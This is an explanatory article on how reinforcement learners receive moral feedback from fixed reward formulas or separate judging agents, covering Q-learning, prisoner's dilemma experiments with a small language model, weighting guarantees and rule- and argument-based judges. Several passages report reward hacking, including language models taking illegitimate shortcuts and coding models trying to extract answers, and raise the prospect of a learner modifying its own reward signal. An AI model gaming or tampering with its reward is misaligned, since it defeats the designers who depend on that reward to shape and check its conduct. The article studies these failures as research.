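# Judging Agents and Fixed Reward Functions for Moral Feedback in Reinforcement Learning

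## How a learner receives moral feedback, and what can count as a judge

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. Researchers in machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically, took up the method in the 2010s because the score is an obvious place to put moral feedback. Conduct that people approve of scores higher than conduct they condemn.

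Designers can produce that feedback with a fixed reward function, a formula written before training that assigns a number to each combination of situation and action and never changes. They can also set up a judge, a mechanism separate from the learner (the program in training) and from its task, which inspects what the learner did and issues a verdict. A judge may apply written rules or be a trained model, such as a language model.

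### One step of learning

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the learning process formally in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the learner receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is always a single number. The learner's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over the long run, not the highest immediate reward.

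Of the many algorithms that do this, Q-learning is the easiest to follow by hand. It keeps a table of estimates, Q(s, a), each standing for the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After every step it corrects one entry. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on training agents to follow norms, gives the correction as

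Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the "max" term is the highest estimated value available from that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks future rewards relative to present ones. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error each update corrects.

In an example with invented numbers, a vase stands between a robot vacuum and a patch of dirt. The robot can drive straight through or go around, and its current estimates are 4 for driving through and 7 for the detour. While exploring, it drives through, knocks over the vase, collects a reward of 5 for reaching the dirt, and lands in a state whose best action has an estimate of 10. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the new target is 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, which is 10 more than the old estimate. The update adds half of that difference, so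 the estimate for driving through rises from 4 to 9 and is now higher than the estimate for the detour.

Now suppose moral feedback subtracts 12 points for the broken vase. R falls to −7, the target falls to 2, and the entry drops from 4 to 3, so the detour stays ahead. The update handles the 12 points exactly as it handles the 5, and the arithmetic is the same whether they came from a formula, a rule-based program or a person. Because R is a single number, if several judges assess the same action, somebody has to choose an aggregation, a way of turning their verdicts into one number, such as the average or the minimum.

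### What a task reward leaves out

*Reinforcement learning under moral uncertainty*, a 2021 conference paper, points out that a robotic vacuum can clean a room in countless unacceptable ways, including breaking a vase or harming a cat. A reward for clean floors does not account for either. Sutton and Barto make a similar point that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game as a result.

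Reward hacking occurs when a learner gains high reward through behaviour that its designers did not want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it by comparing a true reward, which captures everything the designers care about, with a proxy, the reward that the learner actually gets. The pair is hackable if the true reward and the proxy rank any two policies in opposite orders. The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, although the owner values the attic at 1 and the other two rooms at 2. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, and omitting the kitchen is harmless.

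Skalse and colleagues proved that once a learner may use any policy, including ones that choose at random, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one reward is constant. "Hackable" means only that the rewards rank at least two policies in opposite orders, and training may not find those policies. To indicate how often it does, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five.

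The problem also occurs in language models trained with reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often language models took illegitimate shortcuts in tasks with software tools, and found rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, compares R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3, its sibling model without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The survey calls the comparison suggestive, which seems right for a single model family. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models in an environment from which the answers could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to extract them.

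Adding a moral term to the reward does not solve the problem, because that term is also a proxy. Chaput describes a hypothetical case in *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments*, a chapter of his work on learners that trade energy in a simulated smart grid. A learner hoards energy at one step so that it can give the energy away at the next and collect a high reward for generosity.

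### From a hidden standard to separate judges

The idea that a machine's moral standard can be written down or learned predates its use in reinforcement learning. Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) survey earlier systems in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*. Briggs and Scheutz gave a robot logical rules for rejecting improper instructions. MedEthEx, a medical ethics adviser from 2006, started with a written list of duties and inferred their priority from example cases. In the same year, Guarini trained a neural network on dilemmas labelled "permissible" or "impermissible". Abel and colleagues objected that none of these systems could act in the world and learn what was ethical at the same time.

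Their own proposal assumes that there is one true ethical utility function and makes it part of the environment's hidden state. The learner has to infer the function from clues, as it might infer the position of an object behind a wall. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd dilemma by Stuart Armstrong. The learner thinks there is a 50% chance that baking people cakes is ethical and a 50% chance that killing them is. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical and 0 otherwise, while killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical and 0 otherwise. The learner can also ask a companion which is ethical without losing any reward. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, killing straight away has 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and asking first and then acting on the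 answer has 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. The best policy is therefore to ask, but without that option it would be to kill. In Armstrong's earlier formulation, a learner could sometimes do better by avoiding information about what was ethical. Abel and colleagues remove that incentive, because new information changes the learner's beliefs but never its objective.

In their other dilemma, Burning Room, a robot must fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. It doesn't know whether its owner values the object or the robot more, and asking reduces its reward by 0.5. Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask if there is a fire. Their listed values support this only if the robot already thinks its owner probably values the object more. If it considers both possibilities equally likely, asking is worth at most 5.6, while the slow, safe route is worth 5.7. In both dilemmas a human answers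 the learner's questions, but nobody scores its conduct. The rewards come from a table that the researchers wrote as part of the environment.

*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) replaced the written moral standard with data on human behaviour. It assumes that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever goal people are pursuing, and combines a policy taken from that behaviour with the learner's own, so designers need to specify only the task. This approach has no judge either, and its standard is only as good as the assumption about human behaviour.

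Chaput, Duval and colleagues introduced the judge as a separate component in 2021. Chaput describes moving the reward computation from the environment into judging agents, one for each moral value. Each judging agent has its own inputs, knowledge and reasoning, and designers can replace it without altering the learner. Chaput favors this design mainly because regulators and lay users find mathematical reward formulas hard to read, and because some moral considerations are easier to state as rules than as equations. The judging agents in his first model, LAJIMA, use logical rules, and those in AJAR, which he developed with Alcaraz and others, use networks of arguments.

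In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024. They found 605 results and kept either 62 or 48, as the paper gives both figures. Publications rose from 2020 and peaked in 2023. They classify 22 works as modifying the reward function and eight as modifying the policy directly, so moral feedback through the reward is the dominant approach. The works agree much less on the content of that feedback. Consequentialist approaches, rule-based approaches and approaches that rely on the values of human experts each account for about a dozen papers, and most papers do not state their ethical theory. Research teams also rarely share test environments.

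### Three choices hidden in "agent or function"

The judges in the 2021 system follow rules that people wrote by hand, in a language similar to Prolog. Vishwanath and colleagues mention the system in passing as a judging agent "trained with ethical values", but the judges were not trained. The mistake is easy to make because the term "judging agent" specifies only one of three separate choices, and readers may guess the other two.

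Designs for moral feedback differ in three ways. First, a separate component can compute the moral evaluation, or the evaluation can be part of the task's reward or of the learner. Second, people can write the standards, or a training process can extract them from data, which makes the component a learned judge. Third, the judge can stay the same while the learner trains (a frozen judge) or receive updates along the way (a changing judge). The usual labels in machine ethics, "top-down" for written norms and "bottom-up" for learning from data, do not distinguish these choices. For example, Chaput calls his system a hybrid because the learners learn while the judges follow rules, although all of its standards are written.

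| Where the evaluation happens | Origin of the standards | During training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the task's reward | Written | Frozen | The reward table of Cake or Death; moral payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma |
| In the learner | Learned | Frozen, unless someone re-estimates it | A policy taken from human behaviour and combined with the learner's own |
| In a separate judge | Written | Frozen | Chaput's four rule-based judges, all active throughout |
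| In a separate judge | Written | Changing | The same judges, switched on one at a time |
| In a separate judge | Learned | Frozen | A reward model trained on human preferences and then left alone |
| In a separate judge | Learned | Changing | A reward model that its designers retrain on fresh feedback |

Chaput ran both settings that use written rules. In the changing one, only the affordability judge is active at first. The environmental sustainability judge joins at step 2,000, the inclusiveness judge at step 4,000 and the security of supply judge at step 6,000. The reward models in the last two rows are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes such a model as a learned approximation of human preferences. A language-model judge can fall in either row, and it counts as changing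 if it shares weights with the learner.

Nothing in the table sets agents against functions, and for frozen judges the two are not opposites. Alcaraz writes out AJAR, complete with its judging agents, as a composition of functions. In slightly simplified notation, the reward in state s is

R(s) = g( R_task, J₁(ε₁(s)), …, Jₙ(εₙ(s)) )

For each judge, ε selects the arguments that apply in the current state and J turns them into a number. The function g then combines the judges' numbers with the task reward. If the arguments and functions stay the same and g is a plain average, the same state and task reward always produce the same result, so the judging agents are mathematically a fixed function. Calling them agents describes how the designers organised the calculation. This organisation is useful because people can read each judge's rules and remove or replace one judge without changing the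 others.

The same reasoning applies to a trained model. Once its parameters stop changing, it is a rule for turning inputs into outputs, even though nobody wrote the rule down and perhaps nobody can read it. A language model that samples its answers at random can score the same action differently each time, but it still fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of a reward function, which can return a probability distribution over numbers.

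There are two qualifications. First, the function must take in everything the judge reads. AJAR's judges see the whole state of the simulation, including what other learners consume, so a learner with a narrower view can get different rewards for the same action in situations it cannot tell apart. Second, a judge's scoring can change without anyone editing its rules. One of the scoring formulas Chaput tried divides by the largest number of arguments that have applied at once so far. Whenever that maximum rises, the same conduct earns less, for example a third instead of a half, so the formula is not a fixed function of situation and action.

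Advocates of these designs disagree first about whether the learner can exploit the judge's errors. A false positive, a bad action that the judge approves, earns the same reward as a good one, and both written and learned judges can produce false positives. Advocates also disagree about whether the learner can influence the judge itself. Sutton and Barto treat the reward computation as external to the learner because the learner must not be able to change it arbitrarily, but this is an assumption of the model that a particular machine may not satisfy. Nick Bostrom objected in 2014 that a sufficiently intelligent learner would modify its own reward signal. Abel and colleagues replied that this applies only to a learner that maximises the rewards it observes, not to one that knows its reward function and plans by it. A learner can also influence the judge in a more ordinary way if designers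 retrain the judge on the learner's behaviour. The last question is whether, when training ends, the learner has acquired a moral standard, a habit of avoiding penalties, or a knack for satisfying one particular judge. This is much harder to answer for a language model that writes out reasons for what it does than for the vacuum, where the only lasting effect of moral feedback was a 3 in the table instead of a 9.

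## The case for a fixed, written reward function

People who favor a fixed reward function for moral feedback usually compare it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward model learns from raters' choices between a language model's answers. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) objects that such feedback is expensive to collect and often comes from an unrepresentative group of raters. The values it teaches also remain implicit, so a learner may pick up some that nobody discovers until after deployment.

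Critics can read a written reward function, work out what it rewards and object before anyone trains a learner on it. It takes little work to apply because no rater has to review the learner's actions. It also gives every learner the same number for the same action in the same situation, which a panel of raters cannot guarantee. The formulas that Tennant and her colleagues use are one or two lines long, so Chaput's complaint that lay people struggle to read reward formulas applies less to them than to those in his energy grid.

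### Two moral theories as arithmetic

The formulas come from an earlier study of much simpler learners, *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), in which pairs of Q-learners played three two-player games for 10,000 rounds each. One type of learner was selfish, and the other five each had a moral reward. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, and the deontological reward was a penalty of 5 for breaking a norm of reciprocity. The "kindness" reward was a bonus for every cooperative move, the "equality" reward measured how evenly the players split their points, and the last reward mixed kindness with equality.

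The equality formula, 1 − |a − b| / (a + b) for payoffs a and b, shows how much a short formula can leave out. In the study's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperative opponent gets 4 points and the opponent gets 1, so the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 2, but both outcomes score 1 because the payoffs are equal.

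The 2025 study applied the same utilitarian and deontological rewards to a language model playing the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Each round, both players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns one point more than cooperating whatever the opponent does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

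Deontological ethics judges actions by whether they conform to norms. Tennant and colleagues reduce it to one norm, which forbids defecting against an opponent who cooperated in the previous round:

R = −3 if the learner defects now and the opponent cooperated last time
R = 0 for any other legal move

Utilitarianism judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare, so its formula adds up the points:

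R = learner's payoff + opponent's payoff

A combined formula gives the learner its own payoff minus 3 whenever it breaks the norm. The table lists every reward for a round after the opponent cooperates.

| Learner's move | Opponent's move | Selfish (own payoff) | Utilitarian | Deontological | Payoff plus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
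| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 | −3 | −2 |

If the opponent defected last time, the deontological reward is 0 in all four rows and the combined reward equals the selfish one. The other two columns stay the same.

Under the utilitarian formula, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting whatever the opponent does. Under the combined formula, cooperating earns 2 points more after the opponent has cooperated, and defecting earns 1 point more after the opponent has defected. All the formulas also give −6 for any answer that is not a legal move, which is twice the penalty for a betrayal. This penalty keeps the model's output usable and has no ethical purpose. The researchers also tried −15 and −100.

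### Training a small language model on the formulas

The learner was Gemma2-2b-it, an open Google model with about two billion parameters. Its prompt contained the payoff table and both players' previous moves. The prompt labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and never mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, so that the model could not just repeat text about the game from its training data. The question was which move would earn the highest score, and its wording stayed the same under the moral rewards.

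Tennant and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that adjusts a model towards outputs with higher reward, and added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Each run had 1,000 episodes and changed about 5% of the parameters on a single graphics processor. In the main experiments, the opponent played tit-for-tat, which copies the learner's previous move. In others, the opponent was a second language model that was also being trained. The researchers averaged results over five runs and left out a few early runs in which the model never produced a legal move.

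With the selfish reward, the model learned to defect nearly all the time, which scores poorly against tit-for-tat. Over five rounds that start with the opponent cooperating, constant defection earns 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8 points, while constant cooperation earns 15. The model seems to have learned which move scores higher in a single round, but not how that move affects the next round.

The moral rewards worked much as intended. The deontological learner soon almost never defected against cooperators. It also came to prefer cooperation in general, although its reward was 0 for either action against a defector. The utilitarian learner reached mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat. The learner with the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often across the five runs, but it also avoided defecting against cooperators. When two language models trained against each other, the utilitarian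 and combined learners defected slightly more.

The researchers then tested whether moral rewards could reverse learned selfish behavior. They trained the model on selfish rewards for 500 episodes, then on one of the moral rewards for another 500. They call this "unlearning", meaning a change in the model's priorities rather than the removal of knowledge. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models trained only on moral rewards. In later tests, the retrained models played similarly to those models but still did somewhat worse on the moral measures. Because the retrained models had half as many episodes of moral reward, the experiment can't separate the effect of earlier selfish training from the effect of less moral training.

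### Transfer to other games

A formula written for one game is more useful if what the model learns carries over to others, so Tennant and colleagues tested the trained models on four other games. The prompts kept the same format but used the new labels "action3" and "action4", and the opponent moved at random. They measured moral regret, the gap between the highest moral reward available in a game and the reward the model got.

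The model trained on the deontological norm had very little deontological regret in all five games. It mostly defected after the opponent had defected and almost never after the opponent had cooperated. The utilitarian model did just as well on this measure by almost always cooperating, so low regret does not by itself show that a model has learned the norm. The models' different responses to defection are better evidence.

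Constant cooperation lowered the utilitarian score, because the highest joint payoff requires different moves in different games. The table lists the joint payoffs. Its last column shows how far, on average, a learner that always cooperates would fall short of the highest joint payoff against an opponent that cooperates half the time. That column is calculated from the listed payoffs and is not a result from the paper.

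| Game | Both cooperate | One defects | Both defect | Shortfall from always cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 2 | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 | 31% |
| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 | 88% |

Measured regret followed the same pattern. It was lower in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and higher in the other three games, and the utilitarian model did especially badly in Defective Coordination. A general habit of cooperating is enough to explain this. Cooperating always raises the joint payoff in the training game, so the model had no reason to learn anything more specific. The researchers give much the same explanation and add that the model may be unable to take the opponent's previous move into account.

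Some of the transfer may also depend on the labels. When the meanings of "action1" and "action2" were swapped, the selfish model looked very moral and the moral models looked worse, because they all kept choosing the labels they had learned. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. In a version without numbers, about flatmates deciding whether to clean, the models' choices were closer to random but still leaned toward their training.

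The study could not compare training with telling the model what to value. The researchers prompted the untrained model to care about each moral value, but it was no better at producing legal moves than before, so they could not tell what effect the request had. A larger model would probably have managed the format. Later work has tested the same reward formulas against a language-model judge.

### How large the moral reward must be

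The penalty of 3 in the combined formula is large enough because defection never gains more than 1 point in a single round, which is easy to check in a four-cell table. In a larger environment, the gain from misconduct may be spread over many steps. If the penalty is too small, the learner will continue the misconduct despite it.

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto et al., 2021) shows how to calculate the weight an ethical reward needs for an agent to learn to behave ethically. It divides the designer's work into reward specification, which is deciding what conduct earns ethical reward, and ethical embedding, which is giving that reward enough weight. The paper's method covers only ethical embedding.

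It starts with separate reward functions. R₀ is the task reward, R_N penalises violations of norms, and R_E rewards praiseworthy actions that no norm requires. A policy is ethical if it achieves the best possible long-run totals on both R_N and R_E. It is ethical-optimal if it also collects at least as much task reward as any other ethical policy. The learner then trains on a single number:

R = R₀ + w (R_N + R_E)

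Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if at least one ethical policy exists, some weight w is large enough that every policy with the highest total reward is ethical-optimal.

Suppose a learner has only two policies. Policy A earns 10 task points and 0 ethical points, and policy B earns 6 task points and 1 ethical point. With weight w on ethical points, A scores 10 and B scores 6 + w, so B scores higher for any weight above 4. At 4 they tie, and the learner might settle on either.

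Now add policy C, which behaves well half the time and earns 9 task points and 0.5 ethical points. At a weight of 5, A scores 10, B scores 11 and C scores 11.5, so the learner prefers C. To rule out any unethical policy, the weight must exceed

(task points it gains over B) ÷ (ethical points it loses compared with B)

This is 4 ÷ 1 = 4 for A and 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 for C, so the weight has to be above 6. Policies that misbehave only slightly can require very large weights. One that earned 9.9 task points and 0.9 ethical points would require a weight above 39. The proof uses the same reasoning to find the unethical policy that takes the largest weight to rule out. Any weight above that rules out every unethical policy.

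The algorithm computes only part of the convex hull, the set of policies that are each best for some weight, so it doesn't have to compare every policy. It finds the ethical-optimal policies in that part and then calculates a weight under which they score highest. The paper demonstrates this with a small game in which garbage blocks the learner's path. Throwing the garbage aside is quick but may hit someone, while carrying it to a bin is safe but slower.

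*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) simplifies the method to one ethical reward and one weight, as in the example above. The learner estimates future task reward and future ethical reward separately, and chooses actions by their weighted sum. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez extended the guarantee to environments with several learners. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extended the guarantee to ranked lists of values in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026). Their learner behaved differently depending on how the designers ranked safety, comfort and achievement (its own task). They also measured how much computation the guarantee requires as the number of values grows.

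The guarantee holds only if the environment has finitely many states and actions, the learner's policy does not change with time, and the ethical rewards are already correct. Getting the rewards right is the hard part for most moral questions. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, so a learner that stops training early, or a language model that never finds the optimum, may behave differently.

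The assumption that an ethical policy exists is stronger than it sounds. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare it to the principle that "ought" implies "can", but their definition requires one policy to be best on both norms and praiseworthy conduct. Moral dilemmas can violate this assumption. For example, if a robot can rescue someone only by breaking a norm against entering private rooms, the policy that best follows the norms is not the one that earns the most praise. No policy is then ethical by their definition, so the theorem does not apply.

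A weighted sum has limits even when the weight is well chosen. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) points out that changing the weight can recover only policies on the convex hull. In the example, no weight makes a compromise worth 7.5 task points and 0.5 ethical points the best choice, because it beats A only if the weight is above 5 and beats B only if the weight is below 3.

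The same paper notes that averages let good episodes make up for bad ones. A policy that breaks a norm once in every episode has the same average as one that breaks it ten times in every tenth episode, although people might judge the two very differently. This becomes a problem when some violations are unavoidable. If the learner can avoid them all and the weight is high enough, averaging does no harm, because the average penalty is zero only if practically every episode is free of violations.

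### Norms that no such formula can express

David Abel and Michael Littman, who co-wrote the 2016 proposal to hide the moral standard in the environment, later studied a more basic limit of reward functions. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that even a designer who knows exactly which policies are acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward function that makes the learner prefer them, because for some sets of policies none exists. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and possibly the next state, but not on earlier events.

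In one of their examples, a learner on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. In a simpler version with an obvious moral reading, a robot handles requests from two people, one after the other, and can grant or refuse each. The designer wants it to treat them alike, by granting both requests or refusing both, and doesn't mind which. Let g₁ and g₂ be the rewards for granting the two requests, and r₁ and r₂ the rewards for refusing them.

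- Treating them alike earns g₁ + g₂ or r₁ + r₂.
- Treating them differently earns g₁ + r₂ or r₁ + g₂.

The totals for the two fair policies add up to g₁ + g₂ + r₁ + r₂, and so do the totals for the two unfair ones. The fair policies therefore can't both score higher than the unfair ones, whatever numbers the designer picks. This is because fairness depends on how the decisions relate to each other, and the reward scores each decision separately.

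Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, mostly in small environments with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward function could express each set. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies in a set became less alike. Real moral norms aren't random sets of policies, so these figures are weak evidence of how often designers would run into the problem.

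The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment and any of these tasks, either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. The algorithm compares the acceptable policies with neighbouring policies and solves a system of linear inequalities. A designer who can list the acceptable policies can therefore find out before training whether a fixed reward function will work.

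The usual remedy is to put more history into the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the limit applies to rewards defined on the same state space as the environment. If the robot's state during the second request includes its first decision, the formula can subtract points if the second decision doesn't match it. Tennant and colleagues also include the previous round in the learner's state. Without it, their deontological formula would have to score betrayal and retaliation the same way.

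Including history makes learning harder, though. A complete record of 20 yes-or-no decisions has 2²⁰ possible values, or just over a million, and the learner would have to learn what to do for each one. For the fairness norm, the learner only needs to remember the first decision, which has two possible values, but the designer has to know which part of the past matters.

More history does not help with norms about situations that never occur. If nobody ever asks the robot a certain question, a robot that would have lied collects the same rewards as one that would have told the truth, so no reward can rank one above the other.

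Another remedy is to use several reward functions instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of policies that choose a fixed action in each state. The paper gives no algorithm for checking particular cases, and most learning algorithms still need a single number.

### Cases that the designer did not foresee

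The most common objection is more practical. Somebody has to write the formula before training, and it will miss or wrongly score situations that nobody thought of. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs rewards specific to each environment, while human feedback can cover anything that people can describe in words. Their utilitarian formula also requires the learner's designers to know or reliably estimate both players' payoffs. The deontological formula needs only a memory of one move, which makes it easier to use outside a game.

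Even within the prisoner's dilemma, the deontological norm has a large gap. Once both players have defected, each can keep defecting forever without a penalty, earning 1 point per round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. In their 2023 paper, Tennant and colleagues warned that blindly following a norm that is too narrow can have bad consequences. They also warned that building any single moral theory into machines, without considering how it interacts with others, could produce societies of exploitative or defenseless agents.

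Abel and colleagues give this objection a mathematical form. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments even though no single function works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the learner will face may be unable to write a suitable formula, even if they know exactly what is right. This weakens the argument that a formula is the same for every learner, since a formula that is right in one environment can be wrong in another.

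Supporters can answer that language models may carry a lesson from one environment to another, as the deontological model partly did. Designers can also combine several moral rewards in one learner to reflect people's different values. Tennant and colleagues suggest this as future work, and Tennant has since proposed adding learned rewards. Vishwanath and colleagues conclude from their review that existing methods for handling several objectives and constraints can already produce a good deal of ethical behaviour. They urge researchers to treat that as settled and to work on how to represent ethics in those objectives. By their account, the embedding problem is much closer to a solution than the specification problem. A learner can also game an imperfect specification.

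Probably the best defense of a written formula is that its gaps are at least visible. After a bad outcome, engineers can find the line responsible, change it and train again, which is much harder when the values are inside a reward model. But the formula doesn't necessarily show how a model trained on it will behave. In Defective Coordination, the utilitarian formula correctly assigns 8 points to mutual defection and 2 to mutual cooperation, yet the model trained on it cooperated.

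## Judging agents that reason from written rules and arguments

To write a reward formula, a designer has to express a moral standard as arithmetic. Chaput and his colleagues let designers write rules or arguments instead, and a program converts the resulting verdicts into a number. They tested the approach in a simulated smart grid, where households, offices and a school decide how much energy to consume, store, buy and give away. Each of four judging agents covers one value:

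- Security of supply: the learner should meet its own need for comfort.
- Affordability: it should not pay too much.
- Inclusiveness: comfort should be spread evenly across all the learners.
- Environmental sustainability: it should avoid trading with the national grid.

### Why one judge for each value

Designers of such a system usually can't say in advance which action is best, because that depends on long-term consequences that nobody can compute. *Designing a reward function through symbolic judgments* assumes that they can tell whether an action supports or violates a given value. The judges therefore rate only the current step. The learning algorithm accounts for later consequences, since its estimates include the rewards that tend to follow an action.

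Chaput's main reason for using judges is legibility. A reward describes the behaviour that designers expect, so people who can read the reasoning behind it should find it easier to understand what the learner ends up doing. Ethicists and energy experts, who may know more about the moral questions than programmers do, could also help write the rules.

Chaput considers it important that designers can revise one judge at a time, because a society's moral consensus changes and the learner has to adapt.

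He also expects several judges to give richer feedback than one. Each judge's rules can stay short because they cover a single value, and future judges might negotiate with each other over the final reward. But in the first two versions of the system, the program loses most of this richness at the last step, when it merges the verdicts into one number.

### LAJIMA: verdicts from rules

LAJIMA adapts Ethicaa, an earlier design by Cointe and colleagues in which agents judge their own planned actions or the behaviour of others. Chaput kept only the part that rates an action as good or bad. After each step of the simulation, every judge goes through the same procedure:

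1. It turns each number that the learner observed into a named belief. A storage reading of 0.27, for example, becomes "storage(0.27)".
2. It splits the learner's action into its components. An action consists of six numbers between 0 and 1, which the judge converts into amounts of energy. A household's range is 2,500 watt-hours, so a value of 0.78 for consumption from the grid means 1,950 watt-hours.
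3. It checks each component against its rules and labels it moral, immoral or neutral.
4. It divides the number of moral labels by the number of moral and immoral labels together. If every label is neutral, the result is 0.5.

Under one of the sustainability judge's rules, buying energy from the national grid is moral up to 100 watts and immoral above that.

The program then averages the judges' numbers. In Chaput's example, an action has three components and two judges rate it:

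| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Moral | Neutral | Neutral | 1 ÷ (1 + 0) = 1 |
| Judge 2 | Immoral | Immoral | Moral | 1 ÷ (1 + 2) = 1/3 |

The reward is the average of 1 and 1/3, which is 2/3. If the program instead pooled all the labels before dividing, two of the four would be moral and the reward would be 1/2. Averaging judge by judge gives each value equal influence, even if one judge has an opinion on only one component. Choosing between these methods is a moral decision, although it looks technical.

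### AJAR: arguments that defeat other arguments

Alcaraz, Chaput and others replaced the rules with arguments in *AJAR* (2023). Each judge has a list of arguments about its value, such as "the learner gave energy away", and each argument applies only in situations that meet its condition. Designers mark each argument as a pro (the action was moral), a con (the action was immoral) or neutral, and specify which other arguments it attacks. An attack means that accepting one argument is a reason to reject another. The idea comes from abstract argumentation, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995.

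To decide which arguments count, the judge first ignores those that don't apply. It then accepts every remaining argument that nothing attacks and discards any arguments they attack. This may leave other arguments without an attacker, so the judge accepts those too and repeats the process until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension. Chaput uses this method because it always produces exactly one set of arguments and a computer can find it quickly.

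One of his examples has three arguments:

- A: the learner did not consume too much.
- B: the learner consumed more than the average. B attacks A.
- C: the learner had been short of energy for several steps. C attacks B.

If all three apply, nothing attacks C, so the judge accepts it and discards B. That leaves A without an attacker, so the judge accepts A too. In effect, C excuses high consumption when the learner is short of energy. Otherwise, C would not apply, and B would defeat A. If two arguments attack only each other, the judge accepts neither.

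LAJIMA's judges receive only the information the learner receives, so they could not use argument B. AJAR's judges have access to everyone's consumption data, which makes their verdicts better informed but raises a privacy problem. Chaput acknowledges that some households may refuse to share this data.

The judge still has to turn the accepted arguments into a number, and Chaput tried several formulas. The simple formula divides the number of accepted pros by the number of accepted pros and cons combined. The difference formula subtracts the share of possible cons that the judge accepted from the share of possible pros that it accepted. The graded formula puts that difference on a scale from 0 to 1. The offset formula divides one plus the number of accepted pros by one plus the number of accepted cons, and caps the result at 1. The table applies these formulas to an invented judge with four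 possible pros and four possible cons.

| Accepted arguments | Simple | Difference | Graded | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 pros | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 pros | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 pro, 1 con | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 con | 0 | −0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 3 cons | 0 | −0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Chaput points out that the simple formula gives no credit for a fourth pro if there are no cons. The difference and graded formulas give credit for it, but a learner cannot earn their highest reward if some pros can never apply together. The offset formula has a more serious flaw, because it gives the highest reward to a learner that triggers no arguments.

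### The learner that hoards energy to give it away

Chaput's main argument for attacks is that they make it easy to fix a reward that a learner is gaming. His example is the hypothetical learner that hoards energy to earn a reward for giving it away. The example illustrates such a fix but is not evidence that it works in practice.

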